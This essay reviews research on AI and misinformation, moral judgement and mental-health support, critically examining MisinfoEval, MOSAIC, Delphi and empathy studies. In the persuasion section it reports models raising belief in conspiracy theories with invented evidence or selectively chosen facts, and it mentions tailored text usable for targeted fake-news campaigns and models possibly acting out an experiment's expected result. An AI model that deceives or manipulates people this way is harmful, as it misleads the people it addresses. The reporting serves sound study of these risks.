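| GPT-4 explanation | 52.2 → 93.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 3.1 → 38.2 |

The verdict was always correct, so a reader who repeated it would have scored 100%. The gains in accuracy look very large, but the accuracy figures afterwards mostly measure how often people accepted the verdict. They also cover only people who chose to open the pop-up.

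Having an explanation seems to have mattered more than what it said. The stock sentence about an AI model contained nothing about the claim, yet it produced about four-fifths of the improvement that GPT-4's explanations made over the bare verdict. GPT-4 used faulty reasoning in 24% of its explanations for the 373 headlines, even though the prompt had given it the right answer. Readers who accept verdicts this readily would probably accept many wrong ones too. Gabriel and her co-authors acknowledge that trust in the system is useful only if its verdicts are accurate.

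The effects on behaviour were more mixed than those on accuracy. GPT-4's explanations led people to flag far more false posts, but also to share about twice as many. The team suggests that some people shared posts to check them with others they trusted. The counts can't confirm this, because a share is counted the same way whether the person believes the post or is making fun of it.

### Tailoring the explanation to the reader

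People tend to be more critical of news that favours the other political side, so the team also had GPT-4 write explanations tailored to a reader's education, gender, race, age and politics. One false headline claimed that special forces had arrested Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official. GPT-4's explanation for a young, white, conservative man described as "uneducated" included the advice "Don't believe everything you read on the internet, mate."

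An explanation counted as aligned if it matched the reader on at least two of these five traits. On a four-point scale, people rated aligned explanations slightly more helpful (2.90) than untailored (2.71) or mismatched ones (2.61). In a further test with 157 people, accuracy was 85.9% with aligned explanations and 76.7% in a comparison group.

The paper describes that comparison group inconsistently, in one place as people who saw untailored explanations and in another as people who saw mismatched ones. If they saw mismatched ones, the result may only mean that explanations written for the wrong reader do harm. In the first experiment, which had different participants, untailored explanations brought accuracy to 93.9%, so there is little sign that tailoring works better than a good general explanation.

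Tailoring also changed the style in ways that look like stereotyping. GPT-4 used harder, more formal language when the prompt described the reader as educated, and its least formal language when the prompt described the reader as Black.

The same prompt can also be used with a wrong verdict. Gabriel and colleagues warn that people could use tailored text for "fake news" campaigns against particular groups or individuals, and they call personalization "a double-edged sword". They didn't measure how well such text would work, since their pop-ups never gave a wrong verdict.

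### A social network of simulated users

MisinfoEval also left out other users, who influence what people believe and pass on. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025, with Gabriel as last author) simulates a small social network with language models in place of users. Each agent has a persona, a list of accounts it follows and a memory of past interactions that fades over time. At each of 40 steps, the software gives each agent a feed and prompts it to like, share, comment on, flag or ignore the posts. The runs began with 50 agents, and about one news post in ten was false.

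The team compared three kinds of moderation with no moderation. With community moderation, agents could attach notes to misleading posts and rate one another's notes, as people do on X. With third-party moderation, a separate language model checked some posts at each step, and the software removed any that the model rated false with at least 90% confidence. The hybrid version used both and lowered the threshold to 70% for posts with community notes.

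Liu and colleagues conclude that all three reduced the spread of false content and raised engagement. Their figures show that engagement rose in every moderated setting, but the claim about false content is doubtful. The table gives the total likes, comments and shares on false posts, with their percentage of all engagement in brackets.

| Model behind the agents | No moderation | Community | Third party | Hybrid |
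|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 125 (1.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 35 (3.0%) | 374 (5.1%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 0 (0%) | 349 (2.5%) | 12 (0.1%) |

Engagement with false posts rose in 8 of the 11 moderated settings, which include two additional versions of third-party checking with GPT-4o. False posts' share of all engagement fell under community moderation with all three models, but rose under third-party checking with two of them. When the third-party checker used GPT-4o without web search, only 22% of the posts it identified as false were actually false. In these results, community moderation did best at limiting engagement with false posts relative to true ones, though hybrid moderation also worked well when Claude ran the agents.

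Whether this applies to real platforms depends on how closely the agents resemble people. To check, the team surveyed 204 people in the United States, built a persona from each person's answers, and showed the people and their agents the same 30 posts. The average numbers of likes and comments per post didn't differ significantly, and people shared slightly more than the agents (p = 0.04). Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulation is realistic. But they compared averages, not each person with the matching agent, and only a tenth of the posts were false, so the check provides little evidence of how either group handles misinformation.

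Earlier research found that false news spreads faster than true news among real users, but it didn't among the language model agents, even without moderation. Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models reluctant to pass on doubtful claims. It is hard to compare ways of stopping falsehoods in a network where they barely spread.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises this kind of objection to the whole field. Maarten Sap, who worked with Gabriel on the hate speech studies, is one of its corresponding authors. The September 2026 version audits 576 simulation studies and finds that 91% break at least one of six rules of sound design. When the auditors gave six frontier models the instructions from these studies, the models correctly identified the experiment's purpose in 65% of cases, so they could be acting out the expected result. In one study of fake news, the prompt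 told agents to show confirmation bias. After the auditors removed that line, the share who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%.

MOSAIC may have a similar flaw. When fact-checking is on, the software also prompts agents to pay more attention to possible misinformation, so some of the apparent effect of moderation could come from that instruction.

Liu and colleagues answer such doubts mainly by comparing their agents with 204 real people. Many simulations offer less, since only 36% of the audited studies met the rule on using real human data as a reference. The researchers concede that their samples and simulations were small and that the agents' stated reasons often didn't fit their actions. They suggest that future work model human biases more fully. This could make the agents more lifelike, but writing the biases into the prompts would partly decide the outcome in advance, which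 the auditors object to.

### Persuasion in both directions

Experiments with real people give better evidence on the danger that MisinfoEval did not measure. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model. The model argued for or against the theory, and people rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

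Standard GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 11.9 points when it argued for it, so the truth had no clear advantage. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. In some conversations it started out defending the theory and ended up arguing against it, while in others it still misled people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context.

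Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. A chatbot's effect on people's beliefs therefore depends heavily on who writes its instructions and which instructions its developer has trained it to refuse.

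Corrections worked, at least in the short term. After GPT-4o had promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief in the theory ended about 3 points below its starting level. People received the correction immediately, which would seldom happen outside an experiment.

The results on sharing were more encouraging, and they are relevant to the puzzle in MisinfoEval. People who talked to the four newer models wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the models argued against a theory, the proportion of people likely to share a post supporting it fell by 24 points, and the proportion likely to share one opposing it rose by 22 points. When the models promoted a theory, the effects on posts were much smaller, even when private belief changed. The researchers knew which side each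 post took, so they could separate endorsement from criticism, which was not possible with MisinfoEval's count of shares. However, these were mock posts that nobody published.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the length and speed of its replies help make conversational AI so persuasive. In text conversations about British policy issues, AI changed people's attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

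AI can change people's behaviour as well as their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on behaviour.

GPT-4's untailored explanations in MisinfoEval averaged 53 words, about the length at which AI lost its advantage over the debaters. A short pop-up therefore probably uses little of a chatbot's ability to persuade, and a longer conversation might correct more beliefs. But if a correction works by supplying facts faster than people can check them, the same method would work for false claims too. The AI in these experiments also had no opponent to point out what it left out, unlike the debaters in the COVID-19 study.

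## Can a language model be trusted with moral questions and with people in distress?

People ask chatbots moral questions, such as whether it is rude to ignore a friend's phone call, and they ask what to write to a stranger who feels hopeless. Gabriel has worked on both kinds of question. No one can look up the answers, as a fact-checker can look up whether special forces arrested Anthony Fauci.

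### Delphi

*Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model that answers everyday moral questions in a few words. Gabriel wasn't one of the paper's ten original authors, but it used the Social Bias Frames data, which she had helped create. A July 2022 revision lists her as an author, and she is one of 18 authors on the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

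The team trained Delphi, a version of Google's T5, on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements. They trained it to label each situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and to give a short verdict in words. Most of the examples came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote after reading situations from sources such as Reddit and the Dear Abby advice column. One rule is that running a blender at 5am is rude. The team expanded 292,000 of these rules into about 1.5 million examples by reversing them, turning them into questions and adding context.

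Delphi's verdicts depend on context. It calls killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". The team wrote 259 situations with varying context to test this. When extra context made people judge an action more or less harshly, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the same amount.

Crowdworkers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers on 1,000 situations held back from training. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Since a few examples helped GPT-3 so much, a good part of Delphi's lead probably came from learning what kind of answer the graders expected. The score measures only agreement with crowdworkers. The workers who supplied the training data were mostly educated, white Americans, and the team didn't record who the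 graders were.

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Delphi also labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. The site had a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms before asking anything.

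Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi for bias more systematically. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was highest for groups defined by wealth or class, at 6.1%, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the team changed the wording to say that people *should* have these rights, the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the apparent bias may reflect real inequality rather than how Delphi rates people. The zero for gender is not very reassuring, though, because visitors to the demo had already obtained sexist verdicts, and stock sentences are a much easier test than people trying to make a system fail.

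### Can a machine learn ethics from a crowd?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) published a critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, within weeks of the demo. The peer-reviewed version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), describes systems of this kind as "unsafe at any accuracy", so its main objections would still apply even if Delphi made no embarrassing mistakes.

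One objection, from Talat and colleagues, is that averaging people's moral opinions tends to reproduce the status quo. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be very close because the ox has a weight that someone can check, but they argue that morality has no such answer for the crowd to converge on. In parts of Europe a majority holds prejudices against Roma people, and a model trained on that majority's judgements could learn the same prejudices. Past majorities also accepted slavery. Moral views changed through argument and dissent, and a model that issues verdicts gives people no way to take part in that process.

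They also reject the team's claim that Delphi only describes what people think. To call an action wrong is to say that people ought not to do it, so a system that issues such verdicts is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. Conflicting views can all appear in a description of public opinion, but they make a guide to conduct contradictory. It is also unclear who should answer for a verdict that does harm. The crowdworkers judged other situations and have no control over the model, and the model can't be held responsible.

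Some of the training data isn't about morality. Delphi's answers include medical advice (it is "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy) and a religious rule (Mormons should not drink coffee).

In the July 2022 revision of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues defend their approach by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed presenting many moral cases to many people and looking for patterns in their judgements. They argue that people haven't agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who programmed in a set of principles would be imposing their own. They accept that crowdworkers share prejudices and think a better system would also need principles of justice to correct the crowd, as Rawls later concluded. They insist that Delphi itself is descriptive, and that drawing conclusions about how people ought to act would take further argument.

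This defence works better for the data than for the model. A survey can show that most respondents found something rude, but Delphi just answers "It's rude", without indicating whose opinion that is or how many people disagreed. The team has also used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing model, and in that use the crowd's opinion does act as a rule. A system that showed how opinion was divided, and among whom, would fit the descriptive aim better.

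The critics' alternative also has a gap. They compare good safety measures to seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. Unlike a seat belt, a chatbot asked for advice has to respond somehow, even if only by refusing, and its developers can't avoid influencing how it responds.

The 2025 paper reports two attempts to correct what Delphi had learned from the crowd. In the first, annotators corrected Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from the public demo, and the team retrained the model on the corrected answers. This cut disagreement with the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. In the second, the team combined Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and used software to look for the verdict that best satisfied all of them. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on hostile questions from the demo and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. However, choosing the ten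 rules brings back some of the personal judgement that the team had hoped to minimise by learning from a crowd.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions. They think theorists and society at large should debate whether a better successor should ever give people direct moral advice.

### Replies to people seeking support

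Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) begin *Can AI Relate* with a disclaimer that the paper "does not endorse the use of large language models (LLMs) for psychotherapy". They wanted to test the models because mental-health services were already using them, sometimes with bad results. A chatbot called Tessa, for example, had given dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Gabriel returned to the subject in her 2026 talk at USC.

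The team collected 12,513 posts from 26 Reddit forums related to mental health, along with 70,429 replies from other users. Two licensed clinical psychologists rated replies to 50 of the posts. GPT-4 wrote 56% of these replies and Reddit users wrote the rest, and the psychologists didn't know which were which.

The clinicians rated how much the replies encouraged the person's own efforts to change, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first clinician gave the human replies an average of 2.08 and GPT-4's replies 3.08, and the second gave them 2.31 and 3.13. The paper reports that GPT-4 was 48% better, which matches the first clinician's scores, but the second's give about 35%. Percentages don't mean much on a scale that starts at 1, and the difference in points is between 0.8 and 1. That is still a clear advantage over untrained strangers, but the study didn't compare GPT-4 with therapists or check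 whether anyone's behaviour changed.

Both clinicians also rated GPT-4 higher for warmth and for asking about the person's feelings, but they disagreed on whether it was better at showing that it understood the person. One found its replies too direct. The team suggests that some clinicians may feel GPT-4 is "talking down" to patients because it often acts as an adviser and can't draw on similar experiences of its own.

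### Less empathy for some posters

The team next checked whether GPT-4 responded equally well to people of different races. Reddit users seldom state their race, so the researchers had GPT-4 infer it from each post or mark it as unknown. They gave it an example in which one clue was a mention of "knotless braids", a hairstyle associated with Black culture. A co-author checked 100 posts by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on race for 94% of them, though these may include many posts where both found no sign of race.

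To score empathy, the researchers trained three classifiers on an existing set of human-rated replies. One detected emotional warmth, one signs of understanding, and one attempts to explore the person's feelings. These classifiers, not clinicians, scored all the replies used to compare empathy across races. The comparison covered 253 posts from people GPT-4 labeled as Black, 58 from those it labeled as Asian, 47 from those it labeled as White, and 520 from people with no identifiable race.

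GPT-4's replies scored lower for Black and Asian posters. The gap was 5 to 17% for Asian posters. For Black posters, it was 2 to 13% in the abstract and 2 to 15% in the body of the paper, probably because the first range covers only the comparison with posters of unknown race, while the second also covers the comparison with White posters.

Human replies had a similar gap, scoring about 11% lower for Black posters and 12% lower for Asian posters than for White posters. With one of the prompts, GPT-4's gap between Asian and White posters was 17%, larger than the gap in human replies.

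It is less clear that race itself caused the gap. A separate experiment took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity and added either a direct statement of race and gender or a hint. GPT-4's average empathy score stayed between 0.47 and 0.55 across these versions, compared with 0.53 for the original posts. Scores for human replies varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54. If identity cues alone barely affect GPT-4's empathy scores, part of the gap on real posts may come from what people wrote about or how they wrote it. Eleven posts are too few to settle the question, and a person who gets a less empathetic reply is worse off whatever the cause.

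The team tried five instructions with GPT-4. Three asked it to reply in the style of a social media post, a mental-health forum or a clinician. The other two also asked for the forum style, but one told GPT-4 not to use information about race, gender or age, and the other told it to do so. Only the instruction to use this information removed the statistically significant gaps. Telling GPT-4 to ignore race did not remove them, perhaps because the model still responds to differences in the text that correlate with race.

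This fix is easy to apply, but it may not carry over to other models. GPT-3.5 still showed significant gaps under both instructions about demographics. The groups of Asian and White posters were also small, so a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The team recommends testing each chatbot across demographic groups and urges lawmakers to regulate the area to protect patients' safety and privacy. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the size of its gap is weak evidence about current chatbots, though the method would work on them too.

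### Training a chatbot on several goals

Demand has grown since then. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that about a million ChatGPT users a week discussed suicidal planning or intent. A randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025) also provides some evidence that a chatbot designed for therapy can help. Patients improved substantially and rated their relationship with the chatbot as comparable to one with a human therapist. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) cites the estimate and the trial as reasons to study how developers should train such systems. Gabriel supervised the project.

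The team surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental disorder in the past two years, 124 of them UCLA students. When asked what mattered most in therapy, 62.7% put empathy first. Respondents also gave high ratings to active listening, trust, respect for the patient's autonomy and support for self-motivated change, and the averages for all five qualities were between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5. The researchers added safety to these five because clinical practice requires it.

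They then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on pairs of better and worse replies, a method called preference training. Mistral generated five replies to each of 2,379 Reddit posts. GPT-5 role-played patients with personas based on the survey answers and ranked the replies for each goal, and the best and worst replies for that goal became a pair. Ordinary preference training on empathy makes the more empathetic reply more likely relative to the other, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

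To include safety, the team trained a separate model to score how safe a reply is. With equal weight on both goals, the quantity that training tries to minimise for each pair is

−log σ(2βΔ − m)

Here Δ is how far training has shifted the model towards the more empathetic reply, measured in log-probability relative to the starting model. β controls the penalty for drifting from that starting model, m is the safety score of the more empathetic reply minus that of the other reply, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

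At the start of training, Δ is zero, and training pushes the model towards the empathetic reply with a strength proportional to σ(m). This value is 0.88 if the empathetic reply is also safer by 2 points, but only 0.12 if it is less safe by 2 points. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the more empathetic reply is also the safer one.

The team compared seven models in pairs on 600 new posts. The table gives the average share of these comparisons that each trained model won.

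| Training method | Empathy wins (%) | Safety wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training on empathy only | 93.6 | 47.8 |
| Empathy pairs adjusted for safety | 77.6 | 62.6 |
| Both sets of pairs in one formula | 70.8 | 62.7 |
| Two separately trained models merged | 52.5 | 58.4 |
| Copying the most empathetic replies | 20.9 | 44.8 |

Adding safety to the training lowered Mistral's win rate on empathy by 16 points and raised its win rate on safety by about 15. These rates compare the model with other models, so a safety win rate of 47.8% doesn't mean that fewer than half of its replies were safe. The version trained on empathy alone still ranked above both the original Mistral and GPT-4o on safety, but it improved less than the version trained on both.

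### How far to trust the result

GPT-5 judged all of these contests while playing 50 patients whose personas the team had kept out of training. It had also produced the preferences used to train the models. A model that learned to match GPT-5's judgments of empathy would therefore do well in this test even if real patients judged empathy differently. In the COVID-19 debates, giving a model judge a persona did not make it agree more often with the person it imitated, so GPT-5's verdicts here may not match those of real patients.

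The safety gain also shrank when the team added goals. When trained only for empathy and safety, the model beat the original Mistral on safety in 69.8% of direct comparisons and lost in 29.7%. When trained for all five survey qualities plus safety, its average safety win rate was 52.3%, compared with 46.8% for the original, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training being spread over more objectives.

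That fits poorly with their statement that safety must be "a hard constraint". Their method treats safety as one term in a weighted sum, so a large enough gain on other goals can outweigh a loss of safety. A hard constraint would rule out an unsafe reply no matter how empathetic it was.

Six licensed clinicians compared the six-goal model with the original Mistral on 100 posts, without knowing which was which, and preferred the six-goal model on every criterion. This comparison didn't rely on GPT-5, and it is the best evidence in the study that the training helped. However, the clinicians never saw the empathy-only model, so only GPT-5's judgement supports the trade-off in the table.

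The clinicians also agreed only weakly with one another. Their agreement was 0.184 on safety and 0.048 on which reply was better overall, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team argues that GPT-5 is about as reliable as a clinician, because it matched the clinicians' majority on overall preference 70.3% of the time, leaving out ties, while individual clinicians matched the majority of their colleagues 65.5% of the time.

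But GPT-5 chose the trained model on every one of those posts, so its 70.3% is how often the clinicians' majority also chose that model. It doesn't show that GPT-5 can tell when the trained model's reply is worse. On safety, where GPT-5's choices varied, it matched the majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for individual clinicians.

Beikzadeh and colleagues suggest using the model to train counsellors or to draft replies for therapists to review, and they call human oversight non-negotiable. They didn't measure whether anyone's symptoms improved, or how the model behaves over a long conversation. The clinicians agreed only weakly on which reply was safer, so a draft that one therapist would stop might get past another. The weak agreement could equally mean that the two replies were often about as safe as each other, but the clinicians' choices between them can't show whether this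 was the case.
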